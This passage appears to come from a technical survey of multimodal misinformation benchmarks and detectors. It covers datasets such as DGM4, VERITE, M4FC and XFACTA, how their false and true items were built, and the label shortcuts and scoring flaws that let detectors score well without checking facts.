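DGM4 has 77,426 pristine pairs and 152,574 altered pairs. The numbers in the table add up to more than 152,574 because 32,693 pairs have both an edited face and an altered caption. Shao and colleagues also blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded a random half of the data, since pictures that circulate online often lose quality.

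The text-swap class pairs genuine captions with mismatched images, much like the same-person pairs in NewsCLIPpings. Text-attribute edits are subtler. *Bridging Pixels and Words* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an athlete celebrating with champagne, where changing "recovered" to "failed" makes the caption claim that he failed to take part in a sprint finish.

Every altered pair has labels for the kinds of edit, a rectangle around the edited face, and a mark on each altered word. A detector has to predict all of these. Researchers call finding the rectangle and the words "grounding".

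### Scoring the location of an edit

For faces, the score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the true rectangle $B$ and the predicted one $\hat B$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(B \cap \hat B)}{\text{area}(B \cup \hat B)}.$$

Suppose the edited face fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector draws a square of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The squares share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 8,000/12,000, or about 0.67. Shao and colleagues report the average IoU and the share of predicted rectangles with an IoU above 0.5 and above 0.75. This prediction would count as correct at 0.5 but wrong at 0.75.

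The scores for words are precision (the share of marked words that really were altered), recall (the share of altered words that the detector marked) and F1, which combines the two. Accuracy would be misleading because few words are altered. If a caption has twelve words, two of them altered, a detector that marks nothing classifies ten words correctly, or 83%, but its F1 is 0. A detector that marks one of the two altered words and two unaltered ones classifies only nine words correctly, but its F1 is 0.4.

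HAMMER, the detector that Shao and colleagues published with the dataset, correctly labelled 86.4% of the pairs as pristine or altered, with an AUC of 0.93. Always answering "altered" would be correct for about 66% of pairs if the test set has the same mix as the whole dataset. HAMMER's average IoU was 0.76, and its F1 on words was 0.71. It detected altered text less well than altered faces, and it did worst on text-attribute edits.

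### What HAMMER learns from the edited faces

Shao and colleagues also trained a version of HAMMER that takes only the image as input. On the part of the data that tests image edits, removing the caption lowered accuracy only slightly, from 86.8% to 86.1%. On the part that tests text edits, removing the photo lowered accuracy much more, from 87.4% to 72.2%.

The face edits mostly test whether a detector recognises output from four editing programs, two that swap faces and two that change expressions. The swapped-in faces are also random celebrities with no connection to the story, whereas a real forger would choose a face to support a claim. And the label "altered" applies whether or not the edit misleads anyone, so a photo edited to make a politician smile a little less counts as a forgery.

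The four programs date from 2020 to 2022. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Multimodal Manipulation Detection*, argue that detectors trained only on final labels tend to overfit such surface artifacts and fail on unfamiliar forgeries. Their dataset, ROM, has 704,456 pairs and adds replaced backgrounds and fully generated pictures, made with newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. It also adds an explanation for each label, but a model wrote the explanations after being given the right answer, so they may give plausible reasons that have little to do with how the forgery could be found.

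Researchers still use DGM4. Chen and colleagues report the best results on it so far, but for the edited faces, better results only show progress in detecting edits made with old software. The text swaps have dated much less because journalists wrote those captions.

### DGM4+ and its impossible scenes

The image edits in DGM4 change only faces. *DGM4+* (Singh, Amarsinghe and colleagues, 2025) adds errors that involve the whole scene, using 5,000 news-style pictures of people in absurd places, created with OpenAI's image generator gpt-image-1. Each prompt combined a role such as mayor or nurse, an event such as a press briefing, and one of about 250 surreal backdrops. One picture shows a teacher addressing students on Mars. A program blurred stray lettering, rejected near-duplicates and kept only pictures with one to three clear faces.

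There are three kinds of caption. For 2,000 pictures, GPT-4o mini wrote a literal description without names or places. For another 1,500, it added a clause about mood, such as "appears anxious". The remaining 1,500 each have a caption about an unrelated person, action and place. The literal captions match their pictures, so the only sign that something is wrong is that the scene is impossible.

HAMMER labelled 19.1% of the new pairs correctly. Singh and colleagues explain that its training data contained no such scenes and that it has no category for them. *SGS* (2025) describes a check that needs no training and compares the person in the picture with the background. This check flagged 94.3% of the same pictures. But every pair in the test is false, so a program that always answered "false" would score 100%, and the test can't measure how often the check would also flag a real picture, such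 as one of a minister in a flooded street.

The lack of real photos also matters for training. If a developer adds these pictures to DGM4, the detector can learn what gpt-image-1 pictures look like, particularly at the low-quality setting that Singh and colleagues used to save money. They also left in mild flaws in faces and hands to expose detectors that rely on local clues. Better generators will remove these flaws, but scenes such as a classroom on Mars will still be impossible. The lasting weakness is that people who want to deceive usually choose a believable setting.

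*MiD-VLM* (Prasad and Chakravarthi, 2026) reports 96.1% accuracy on DGM4+, against 19.1% for HAMMER. But its task is to separate "authentic" pairs from pairs with altered captions, and DGM4+ has no authentic photos. The training set contains 1,400 authentic pairs and 1,050 of each kind of altered caption, the same 40:30:30 proportions as the literal, unrelated and mood captions in DGM4+. The "authentic" pairs are therefore almost certainly the impossible scenes with literal captions, so the teacher on Mars would count as authentic as long as the caption mentions Mars.

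The score shows that the model can tell whether a caption was altered, probably from the wording. The literal captions never name a place, while the program that fills in the templated headlines draws on a list of more than 10,000 cities. The model usually detected that a caption was altered but often failed to identify the altered words, and it marked no words in 207 of the 446 altered captions in the validation data.

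### Machine-written articles with real photos

*Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (Tan, Plummer and Saenko, 2020) introduced NeuralNews, a dataset that uses real photos because convincing fake articles were then easier to generate than convincing fake news photos. GROVER, a language model for writing news, wrote a new article from the headline and text of a *New York Times* article, and a captioning program wrote new captions. The dataset has about 32,000 items for each of the four combinations of real or generated article with real or generated caption.

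Their detector, DIDAN, had to separate real articles from generated ones that kept the original photo and caption. It was 85.6% accurate. Accuracy fell to 81.9% without the photo and to 56.9% without the caption, while guessing would give about 50%. Many of the photos are merely illustrative, like the picture of the national flag beside a story that mentions the British prime minister.

Captions helped so much because they contain names. In one example, the caption names Yaugeni Kralkin, but GROVER's article calls him Jon Vernick. DIDAN has an input that records whether the caption and the article share a name, and removing that input lowered its accuracy to 70.3%.

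Article length is another clue. Of the generated articles, 81.5% have between 11 and 40 sentences, compared with 54.4% of the real ones. On a balanced set, labeling every article in this range as generated and all others as real would be correct about 64% of the time, which is more accurate than DIDAN without captions.

NeuralNews labels an article real if a journalist wrote it and fake if a machine did, whether or not it is true. The clue from names also depends on Tan and colleagues having GROVER write the articles without the captions. A current language model with the caption in its prompt could easily reuse the right name. Even on articles from a larger version of GROVER, DIDAN's accuracy was only 77.6% after training on articles from the smaller version.

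### Generated captions with generated pictures

By 2024, image generators were good enough to produce the photo as well. Huang, Dugan and colleagues (2024) built *MiRAGeNews* from 6,500 captioned *New York Times* photos. They asked GPT-4 to write a fictional, potentially harmful caption for each photo, keeping all the names from the original, and then used Midjourney 5.2 to generate a news-style picture from each new caption. For a separate test, they used captions from the BBC and CNN and two other image generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL.

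The researchers showed picture-caption pairs to 112 graduate students, who recognised 60.3% of the generated pictures and 53.5% of the generated captions. The researchers' detector reached an F1 of over 98% on pairs from the same outlet and generator as its training data, and about 85% on pairs from other outlets and generators. Two general models tested in 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, scored below 24% because they classified most of the generated pairs as real.

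In MiRAGeNews, the picture and caption are always either both real or both generated, so the dataset has no genuine photos with false captions and no generated illustrations of true stories. A detector can therefore ignore the caption and only check whether the picture came from a camera. The hard examples are also dated, because image generators have improved a great deal since Midjourney 5.2. The unseen generators in the test set help to estimate how well a detector handles images from newer generators, but only if researchers keep their output out of the training data.

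Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, pooled the data and split it again at random, so pictures from all three generators could appear in training. Simple classifiers trained on embeddings from existing models then reached up to 92% accuracy on average. Removing the picture at test time lowered accuracy by an average of 26.6 points, while removing the text lowered it by 8.5.

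### Mixing several kinds of falsehood

The fault in a social media post may lie in the text, the picture or their combination, and a detector is not told which in advance. *MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes all three kinds of fault in its 11,000 image-text pairs.

| Class | Pairs | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| False text with a supporting picture | 3,300 | claims from fact-checking sites, altered Wikipedia sentences and ChatGPT rumours, with generated pictures or similar news photos |
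| True text with a misleading picture | 1,100 | Photoshop edits from Reddit and pictures from Midjourney |
| Text and picture that do not fit together | 3,300 | mismatched pairs from NewsCLIPpings, sentiment edits from DGM4, and edited pairs of everyday scenes |
| Real | 3,300 | news photos, Reddit posts and everyday scenes with their original text |

Ten volunteers picked 550 misleading Photoshop edits from 7,693 candidates, leaving out purely aesthetic changes. For the Midjourney pictures, ChatGPT added impossible details to true captions. For example, a caption about boats on the Thames led to a picture with the Queen's face in the river.

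Because each class draws on different collections, a detector can score higher by recognising where an item came from. The altered Wikipedia sentences appear only among the false texts, so an encyclopaedic style is a strong sign of falsehood in this benchmark but not on X. Pictures from 2024 generators will become less representative of newer generated images, but the Photoshop edits chosen by people and the mismatched news photos will remain useful.

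In Sharma and Patil's tests, the pictures mattered more than the text on MMFakeBench too, though less so than on MiRAGeNews. Their best type of classifier averaged 78% accuracy on MMFakeBench. Always answering "false" would score 70% if they merged the three false classes into one, as their binary training objective suggests.

They also tested VLDBench, a 2026 benchmark of vision-language disinformation with 31,339 pairs of an article and an image. It was the hardest of the three, with an average accuracy of 65.5% for the best type of classifier. Removing the image lowered accuracy by 14.2 points, while removing the text lowered it by only 3.5. One likely reason for the smaller drop without text is that the classifiers read at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) per item, so they saw only the opening of a longer article. The result is weak evidence about whether the falsehoods in VLDBench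 lie in its text, and no evidence about whether its pictures contain generator traces.

### "MisCaption This!": false captions for real photos

A vision-language model can also create miscaptioned images by writing false captions for genuine photos. In *Latent Multimodal Reconstruction for Misinformation Detection*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) built the training set "MisCaption This!" from the true pairs in the merged set of NewsCLIPpings. They gave each photo and its true caption to LLaVA 1.6, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and asked for a false version of the caption. They also tried other models, but the open ones mostly paraphrased the caption or described the picture, and GPT-4o mini often refused.

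To choose the prompts, Papadopoulos and colleagues had LLaVA write 1,000 captions for each candidate, then judge whether these and the true captions were truthful. "Create fake news based on the image" produced crude inventions, and LLaVA distinguished true from false captions with 81% accuracy. A prompt to keep the original caption gave 50%, because there was nothing false to detect. After reading samples of the output, they chose four prompts with accuracies of 57%, 62%, 71% and 75%. They share the wording only on request, to avoid helping people who produce misinformation.

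The main difference from a name swap is that LLaVA changes the whole statement and the result still makes sense. Swapping names in captions from the same source put the Indian parliament in Bangladesh and Skeldergate, a street in York, in San Francisco, which are both obvious errors from the text alone. LLaVA turned a protest against austerity into one in favour of it, and people leaving a flooded area into swimmers enjoying themselves. These captions misrepresent what people are doing and why, often without changing a name. The protest photo might include a placard that shows the caption is false, but in the flood photo the scene itself would probably be enough to show this.

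LLaVA also tends to make captions too long. It expanded one about a new shopping centre in Kigali with remarks about the city's thriving economy and the cars parked outside, but added nothing clearly false. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore discarded a false caption, along with its true counterpart, if it was more than a set number of characters longer than the original. A limit of 10 characters keeps only 27.8% of the pairs.

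This filter's effect shows how much a detector can learn from the generator's habits. Without the filter, detectors scored highest on held-out captions by LLaVA, at 79% to 83.4%, presumably because they could recognize many captions by their wordiness. But the limit of 10 characters gave the best results on the real cases in *VERITE*. Even after filtering, writing style can reveal the label, as it can in CHASMA. Newer models write more concisely and more like journalists, so a detector that relies on LLaVA's habits will miss their captions. Researchers could repeat the procedure with a newer model, but only one that doesn't refuse to write the captions.

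### T-IMPACT and the severity of an edit

All these datasets treat trivial and serious changes alike. In *T-IMPACT*, Singh, Yadav and Singh (2026) try to grade how much an edit changes what readers are likely to conclude. They expect forgeries to become harder to recognise from their traces as generators improve, but the question of how far an edit distorts the story to remain.

The dataset has 98,786 items made from news photos and headlines. Of these, 9,656 are unaltered, 48,677 have only an edited photo, 35,357 have only a rewritten headline, and 5,096 have both. A Qwen vision-language model lists people and objects in each photo that could be changed, and other programs outline them and remove, replace or modify them. Qwen also rewrites the headline to match a requested level of severity. For a photo of a construction worker, the mild edit adds glasses, the medium one changes his face,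 and the severe one removes him.

A formula assigns each altered item a raw score:

$$S = 0.35\,T + 0.25\,I + 0.20\,C + 0.15\,A + 0.05\,(1 - V).$$

Here $T$ is a preset weight for the type of object, $I$ measures how out of place the edit is, $C$ how strongly it contradicts the original, $A$ how much it stands out and $V$ how visible the changed region is. With invented values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 0.28 + 0.15 + 0.18 + 0.075 + 0.03, or about 0.72. Singh and colleagues chose the weights by judgement, then adjusted the scores using three people's ratings of 500 items and grouped them into low, medium and high.

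The ratings only weakly support this scale. The raters chose the same level only 17% of the time. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.43 between one rater and the average of the other two. Between the formula and the raters, it was 0.03 before the adjustment and 0.12 after it.

A text-only model ranked the items by severity best, with a correlation of 0.35, and adding image features lowered this to 0.31. But these figures measure agreement with the formula's scores, which hardly follow human judgement. Qwen was given the requested severity when it rewrote a headline, so the text model may have learned how Qwen phrases a mild or a drastic change.

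Singh and colleagues tested how well four models could tell unaltered items from altered ones. The models' AUCs were between 0.46 and 0.53, close to chance. HAMMER, which was trained on the face edits in DGM4, scored lowest. That training helped little with edits that newer software made to objects as well as faces.

The mild edits also raise doubt about whether the "manipulated" label is always accurate. One original headline advertises a £2.3 million Scottish castle that comes with a chance to obtain a noble title. In the mild version, buyers can purchase a historic Scottish castle and claim a noble title for £2.3 million. The rewritten headline is about as true as the original, but the dataset labels it as manipulated.

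## Building a benchmark from cases that fact-checkers found

In a benchmark built from real cases, the false items are claims that people shared and someone later judged to be false. They usually come from fact-checking articles, which document the claim, the verdict and the reasons for it. An article needs further work before it becomes a test item, because the picture may have a red "fake" stamp across it and the claim often comes with words such as "viral" or "supposedly" that give away the verdict. Fact-checkers rarely write about true claims, so benchmark makers have to find true items elsewhere. Their choice of sources can create patterns that a detector learns to use instead of checking the facts.

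### One photo with two captions

Most fact checks of a misused photo quote both the original caption and the false one. Aneja, Bregler and Nießner (2021) built the *COSMOS* benchmark around such pairs. For their unlabeled training data, they collected about 200,000 captioned photos from 18 news outlets, including the *New York Times*, Reuters and the *Guardian*, and used reverse image search to find other pages with the same photos. This gave them 450,000 captions in total.

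The test set has 1,700 items, each a photo with two captions, drawn from the news outlets and Snopes. For the Snopes cases, the researchers copied the text under the article's "Claim" heading. They labelled every item by hand at about 45 seconds each, or about 21 hours in total. Building the whole test set took 100 hours, so they spent most of the time collecting and cleaning the data.

An item counts as out of context if both captions describe the same thing in the photo but refer to different events. The festival photo would qualify if one caption dated it to 2015 and the other to 2022. The label doesn't show which caption is false, a question Aneja and colleagues leave to future research. Two captions that repeated the same falsehood would count as "not out of context". The design also requires a second caption, but someone who comes across a post has only one and must search for another.

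Papadopoulos and colleagues use the test set as pairs of one photo and one caption, with 850 true pairs from news outlets and 850 false pairs from Snopes. Journalists wrote all the true captions and Snopes staff summarised all the false claims, so the wording differs in ways unrelated to the photo, and text-only models can outscore models that also use the photo. Some photos also appear more than once, because Aneja and colleagues labelled up to four caption pairs for each one. In a random sample of 200 pairs, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that about 20% were duplicates.

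### From one article to three pairs

Papadopoulos and colleagues designed *VERITE* to avoid these faults. They started from Snopes and Reuters articles about miscaptioned images and left out articles with other ratings, such as "legend", "scam" or "satire". They accepted a video only if a screenshot clearly captured its content and the claim. This gave them 260 Snopes articles from January 2001 to January 2023 and 78 from Reuters, whose site could be searched only two years back.

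From each article they took the photo, the false claim and the fact-checkers' true account of the photo, and they dropped the asymmetric cases described earlier.

They then edited the captions so that the wording would not reveal the label. They deleted words such as "allegedly" and phrases such as "this is not the case", and rewrote the false caption to follow the grammar of the true one. Both captions begin with a phrase such as "An image shows". The researchers also corrected spelling and grammar, and replaced watermarked or low-quality photos with cleaner copies.

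One example is the collapsed railway bridge mentioned earlier, which people had passed off as war damage. According to Reuters fact-checkers, the bridge collapsed in Murmansk, Russia, in June 2020. For the second photo, Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for "collapsed railway bridge" and chose a photo of a similar collapse in Chile. This gave them three pairs from the article.

| Photo | Caption, in short | Label |
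|---|---|---|
| the Murmansk bridge | collapsed in Murmansk in June 2020 | true |
| the Murmansk bridge | collapsed in 2022 during the Russia-Ukraine war | miscaptioned |
| the Chilean bridge | collapsed in Murmansk in June 2020 | mismatched |

The researchers made 324 mismatched pairs by joining a caption to a second photo that shared something recognisable with it, so that the pair could deceive a reader. With 338 true and 338 miscaptioned pairs, the total is 1,000. As far as anyone knows, the mismatched pairs never circulated, so nearly a third of this benchmark of real cases is constructed. The editing also removes the tone of the original posts by introducing phrases such as "An image shows", which few people trying to stir up anger would use.

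### How much modality balancing prevents

The bridge example also shows modality balancing, in which each image and each caption appears once in a true pair and once in a false one, so that neither alone reveals the label. The Murmansk photo and its caption form the true pair. The photo appears again with a false caption, and the caption appears again with a Chilean photo. But the false caption and the Chilean photo each appear only once, so *VERITE* balances only the original photos and the true captions.

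A program that was given only the captions and could recognise every false one would label all 338 miscaptioned pairs correctly. The other 662 pairs have true captions, so its best option would be to label them all true, which is right for 338 of them. Its accuracy would be 67.6%, about twice that of guessing among three labels. Similarly, a program that was given only the photos and could recognise every replacement photo would reach 66.2%.

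The balancing therefore limits these shortcuts, but a model could still gain a lot from them, which is why rewriting the captions matters. The rewriting seems to have worked, since the text-only models that Papadopoulos and colleagues trained on other data got at most 43.7%. A model trained on part of *VERITE* itself might find more clues.

A test that uses only the true and miscaptioned pairs shows each caption once, so the design no longer prevents a text-only program from scoring 100%. Papadopoulos and colleagues advise against splitting the benchmark this way. Merging the two false classes into one is also risky, because a program that called every pair misleading would score 66.2%.

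### Asking where a photo came from

For 5Pils, Tonglet and colleagues replaced the verdict with questions about the photo's history. For each of the 1,676 images, a program has to determine whether somebody used the image before, and who made it, when, where and why. Guides for fact-checkers recommend these questions.

One photo, for example, circulated as a picture of the civil war in northern Ethiopia, but the fact-checkers found that it showed a joint exercise of American and Ethiopian soldiers. The correct answers are that the photo had appeared before, came from the Ethiopian news outlet *Addis Standard*, dates from 16 August 2019, shows the Hurso Training Center, and was meant to showcase the exercise.

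One of the scores for dates gives partial credit. An answer that is $d$ years off scores

$$\frac{1}{1+d},$$

so August 2020 would score 0.5 and August 2022 would score 0.25. Tonglet and colleagues use the same formula for places, with $d$ in thousands of kilometres.

GPT-4 extracted the answers from the articles. Three students checked the answers for 50 images and, by majority vote, judged 94% to 100% correct, depending on the question. The answer key is still limited to what the fact-checkers wrote. When GPT-4 was itself tested, it correctly named the photographer in one case but scored zero because the article mentioned only a website that hosted the photo.

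The answers show that most of the misused photos were taken in the claimed year or the few years before it, and more than 10% came from news agencies. Pictures that people passed off as the war in Tigray came from as far away as the United States, and those from distant places mostly showed drones or aircraft on exercises.

*M4FC*, a later dataset by some of the same researchers, extends this approach to 4,982 images from 22 organisations in 17 countries. It keeps the questions about the photo's history and adds others, including whether the picture is fake and whether the claim is true. In one task, a program has to write down a post's claim using only a screenshot of the post. One German post placed two photos of a coast side by side and sarcastically remarked that, after more than 100 years, one could clearly see the ever-rising sea level. Gemini 1.5 Flash took the remark literally and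 wrote down the opposite of the intended claim.

In the location task, the program compares the photo with a map or satellite view of the proposed place. Only 65 images had enough background for this. The researchers paired each with the right location and two wrong ones from a list of likely places that GPT-4o generated, making 195 items.

### Where the true items come from

Few fact-checking articles confirm a claim. Only about 5.9% of the original claims in *M4FC* are true, so a program that always answered "false" would be right 94% of the time. *VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), a much larger benchmark not to be confused with *VERITE*, found that only about 0.3% of fact checks yield a claim that is acceptable as it stands. Every benchmark that tests verdicts therefore needs another source of true items.

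For *M4FC*, GPT-4o wrote true captions for out-of-context images by combining the known date, place, people and event in at most 30 words. In one version of the test, a caption replaces the false claim for half of the images that have one, which raises the true share to 26%. The captions also explain why the dataset has 1,998 more claims than images (6,980 compared with 4,982). Replacing half that many false claims would produce almost exactly the reported 26%, so GPT-4o almost certainly wrote more than a quarter of the claims.

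*M4FC* warns that these captions resemble one another and are often more detailed than the false claims, for example by giving exact dates. It advises against training on this version. Also, most of the true claims from fact-checkers are in English or Portuguese, while the Arabic claims are all false, so a detector trained on the multilingual data could learn to label claims false because they are in Arabic.

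Xiao and colleagues instead paired 1,200 fake posts with 1,200 real ones from the X accounts of CNN, Fox News, the *Guardian* and the BBC. They collected about five times as many real posts as they needed, then chose a subset with the same number of posts on each topic as the fake ones. To match the photos, they turned each one into an embedding and used optimal transport, which finds how to move one set of points onto another with the least total movement. This let them select the real posts whose photos, as a group, most resembled those in the fake posts.

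This matching prevents a detector from succeeding by topic alone, as it could if fake posts were about war and real ones about football. Xiao and colleagues describe no similar step for writing style, so a detector could still learn how four newsrooms phrase their posts. They also treat a post as real if its outlet stands behind it, even when the photo comes from an unrelated event. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it flagged a CNN post for using such a photo. The benchmark counted this as an error, though Xiao and colleagues consider such strictness useful.

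Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *XNote*, did much less to match the true and false items. They combined 1,088 misleading X posts with the article text of 1,088 random items from VisualNews. The true items are therefore journalistic prose and the false ones are social media posts, so a program could probably separate most of them by length alone. The articles also date from 2020 or earlier, while the posts reproduced in the paper are from 2023 to 2025.

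The topics differ widely as well:

| Topic | Misleading posts | News items |
|---|---|---|
| War, conflict and geopolitics | 29.2% | 8.6% |
| Conspiracy narratives | 21.1% | 0.1% |
| Entertainment and media | 8.8% | 30.7% |

An item labelled as a conspiracy narrative is thus false more than 99% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the labelling, because GPT-5 assigned the topics after reading the correction attached to each misleading post, and the news items have no corrections. But even with perfect topic labels, random news would probably contain fewer conspiracy theories than posts that other users had corrected. The benchmark is better suited to its other task, writing corrections, because that task uses only the misleading posts.

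Rothermel and colleagues kept each original picture and had models use the fact-checkers' reasons to rewrite the false claim as a true one. For the festival photo, the correction would date the rubbish to 2015. Other models then checked whether people might plausibly share each corrected claim, and rejected 23.1% of the claims.

The style of the corrected claims is a weaker clue to their label here than in *M4FC*, because models from the same two families also reworded the false claims. But each corrected claim replaces the false one it came from, so no picture appears with both. The benchmark is balanced overall but lacks the modality balancing of *VERITE*.

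### The benchmarks side by side

| Benchmark | True items | Who judged the claims | Languages and regions | Period | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSMOS (test set) | captions from news outlets | Snopes and the researchers | English | up to about 2021 | 1,700 photos with two captions each |
| VERITE | fact-checkers' account of the same photo | Snopes, Reuters | English, mainly Western | 2001 to January 2023 | 1,000 pairs |
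| 5Pils | very few | three organisations in India, Kenya and South Sudan | English, mainly South Asia and East Africa | 2019 to 2023 | 1,676 images |
| M4FC | a few checked claims, plus captions by GPT-4o | 22 organisations | ten languages, 17 countries | up to September 2024 | 4,982 images, 6,980 claims |
| XFACTA | posts by four news outlets | BBC-certified journalists, Community Notes | English | January 2024 to April 2025 | 2,400 posts |
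| XNote | random news articles | Community Notes and the researchers | English | posts from 2023 to 2025 among the examples | 2,176 items |
| VERITAS | mostly false claims that models corrected | 104 organisations, with models converting the verdicts | 54 languages | January 2016 to March 2026, with quarterly additions | 25,000 claims |

### Who decided what is false

Professional fact-checkers provide the verdicts for most of these datasets, but a model or a researcher often turns their articles into labels. For *M4FC*, GPT-4o read the articles and extracted the claim, the verdict and about 15 other details. The researchers then paid native speakers of each organisation's language to check samples. The verdicts were more reliable than the other details. If a detail counts as wrong only when both checkers rejected it, 99.3% of the verdicts and 86.2% of the claimed dates were correct. If one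 rejection is enough, the figures fall to 89.6% and 49.6%. Most of the disagreement arose where GPT-4o had found too little information to answer.

Fact-checkers use many different ratings, from "half true" to "three Pinocchios". Rothermel and colleagues convert them to a common scale from −1 to 1. Four language models read the fact-checker's article and score whether the picture is authentic, whether the claim puts it in the right context, whether the text is true, and whether it leaves out something important. The researchers average the models' scores and drop any claim on which the scores differ by more than 1.

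The overall score is the lowest of the last three, because a generated picture is acceptable if the post presents it honestly. In an invented example, the festival photo might score 0.9 for authenticity and −0.8 for context. The procedure would stop there and give the post −0.8. Unlike a single label such as "false", this scheme distinguishes a false date from a forged picture.

Ma and colleagues started with 3,574 Community Notes in which volunteers mentioned an image and said that the post lacked important context. They excluded posts that the volunteers had marked as containing manipulated media. Five graduate students removed posts that were not in English or did not fit the definition, which left 1,577. Two researchers then checked these independently and kept the 1,088 that both accepted. Ma and colleagues don't mention checking whether other users had approved the notes, which X requires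 before it shows a note to the public.

One of their examples shows why this could matter. A post from August 2023 showed a beam of light in the sky and said somebody had apparently photographed it before the fires in Hawaii. The note says the photo shows a SpaceX rocket launch in California in 2019, but a fact check the researchers retrieved for the same post dates the launch to 2018. The note links to an article from April 2019, so its author may have mistaken the date of the article for that of the photo. The note is right that the picture has nothing to do with Hawaii, but a program that wrote a note with the correct year would lose points for it.

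Ma and colleagues count the same post as deceptive, although its author ended by asking whether anyone could confirm the story. The benchmarks made from posts on X keep such wording, while the others mostly replace it. COSMOS uses Snopes's summary of the claim, and models rewrote the claims for *M4FC* and VERITAS. Papadopoulos and colleagues added "An image shows" to their captions, while *M4FC* used GPT-4o with instructions to delete such phrases. A detector's score may therefore depend partly on how well it handles a particular editing style.

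### Which cases get checked

Published fact checks also reflect where the fact-checkers work. The maps in *M4FC* show that most organisations mainly check images said to come from their own country and, after 2022, from Ukraine. The choice of organisations therefore largely determines which places a benchmark covers. *VERITE* leans towards Western countries because it uses Snopes and Reuters, while most of the images in 5Pils come from Asia and Africa.

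Using more organisations reduces the imbalance but does not remove it. The Indian organisation Factly supplies 20.6% of the images in *M4FC*, and the four largest contributors supply more than half. English accounts for 63.8% of the claims in the multilingual version, partly because the researchers translated claims into English from languages with fewer than 40 claims. East Asia, South America and Oceania remain under-represented.

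Collecting the articles narrows the sample a second time. For both 5Pils and M4FC, the researchers searched a web archive for web addresses containing a word such as "photo" or "image", so they missed articles with other addresses. They also removed articles whose pictures had a stamp or other mark from the fact-checkers. Tonglet and colleagues kept 1,692 of 3,424 articles. For COSMOS, Aneja and colleagues excluded altered images. Manipulated and hand-made fake images account for 24% of the false claims in M4FC, and AI-generated ones for 3.6%.

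Rothermel and colleagues lost even more cases because they wanted the original post with its picture or video. They could not retrieve any original for 105,000 fact checks, more than half of those at that stage, and discarded them. As a result, the benchmark probably has fewer posts that platforms deleted. Several of the other sets instead use the picture from the fact-checking article, but that picture may be a cropped or marked copy.

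Community Notes cover different posts because volunteers choose them. Ma and colleagues found that the notes rarely cite fact-checking sites, and the researchers suggest this is because fact-checkers have often not published anything yet. If so, XNote contains many cases that fact-checkers had not yet covered, though with less careful verdicts.

### Dates and training data

Fact checks are public, so a language model may have read them during training. In that case, a high score shows that the model remembers the verdict, which doesn't help it judge new posts. This risk is especially high for *VERITE* because all its articles date from January 2023 or earlier, and some are more than 20 years old.

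Xiao and colleagues chose posts from January 2024 onwards because GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. As expected, GPT-4o did poorly on them without outside evidence. The researchers acknowledge that choosing posts by date protects the benchmark only temporarily, and models with training data from 2025 or later may well have seen these posts or the corrections.

Tonglet and colleagues split 5Pils by date, so that a detector is trained on older cases and tested on newer ones. *M4FC* uses the same kind of split, with test cases from January 2023 to September 2024. Splitting by date keeps the same event from appearing in both the training and test cases, but a large language model's pretraining data may still include text about the test cases.

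Adding new cases regularly addresses the problem more directly. Xiao and colleagues tried this by collecting 500 posts from June and July 2025, from popular accounts that often post about controversial topics. Their own detector labelled 265 of the posts fake and 235 real, and wrote an explanation for each so that human reviewers could check them faster. The risk is that reviewers who see a fluent explanation first will accept some of the detector's mistakes, which would then be recorded as correct answers in the benchmark. Rothermel and colleagues noted in 2026 that the benchmark had not changed for more than eight months.

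Their own pipeline needs no human reviewer, and they have promised quarterly additions until at least the end of 2028. They also found that models scored lower on claims published after the models' training data ended, which is the effect the additions are meant to counter. The additions help only if testers use claims newer than the model, because a score over all 25,000 claims would mix ten years of old cases with a small number of new ones.

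### Size and precision

Most of these sets are small because their cases are checked by hand, which makes it hard to rank detectors with similar accuracy. On the 1,000 pairs in VERITE, a detector with a true accuracy of 50% would typically score between 47% and 53%. The range is wider on subsets. The scores reported earlier for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 240 XFACTA posts differ by only two posts.

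Small datasets are also poorly suited to training. Xiao and colleagues recommend theirs only for testing models that need no further training. Researchers therefore usually train detectors on the much larger constructed datasets. As a result, many detectors learn from news that a program altered and then have to classify posts that people wrote.

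## Checking a photo and caption against evidence from the web

One false pair in NewsCLIPpings combines a caption about David Cameron speaking on a campaign visit to Frinton-on-Sea in Essex with a photo of him addressing Jamaica's parliament in Kingston. The pair looks plausible because the photo does show Cameron speaking. A detector that can search the web can find pages with the same photo that give the actual location, while one that has only the photo and caption has to rely on details of the scene.

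### Searching in both directions

Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz automated this check in 2021. Their program runs two searches for each pair. It sends the photo to Google's reverse image search, which returns up to 20 results. From those pages it collects captions and titles, along with a list of names that Google associates with the photo. It also searches for images using the caption and keeps up to ten. It then compares the caption with the text from the first search, and the photo with the images from the second.

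Many search results are irrelevant, so the program has to decide which ones matter. The researchers' detector, the Consistency-Checking Network (CCN), does this with learned weights. Let $q$ be the embedding of the caption. For each text $j$ that the search found, the network computes a vector $a_j$ for matching and a vector $c_j$ for the content it passes on. The weights $p_j$ and the output $o$ are

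$$p_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot a_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q \cdot a_k)}, \qquad o = q + \sum_j p_j\, c_j.$$

If three texts had matching values of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output would depend mostly on the closest text. CCN weights the names, the pictures and the type of scene in each picture in the same way. A classifier combines the results with CLIP's comparison of the photo and the caption.

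On the merged set of NewsCLIPpings, CCN was right 84.7% of the time. A version of CLIP trained on the same pairs but given no evidence reached 66.1%. A simpler detector that gave all search results equal weight reached 70.6%, so much of the gain came from picking out the relevant ones. Text was the most useful evidence, as removing captions and titles lowered an early version's accuracy from 73.5% to 57.4%, while removing pictures lowered it to 62.5%. These scores date from 2021, and a 2024 detector reached 93.5% on the same test.

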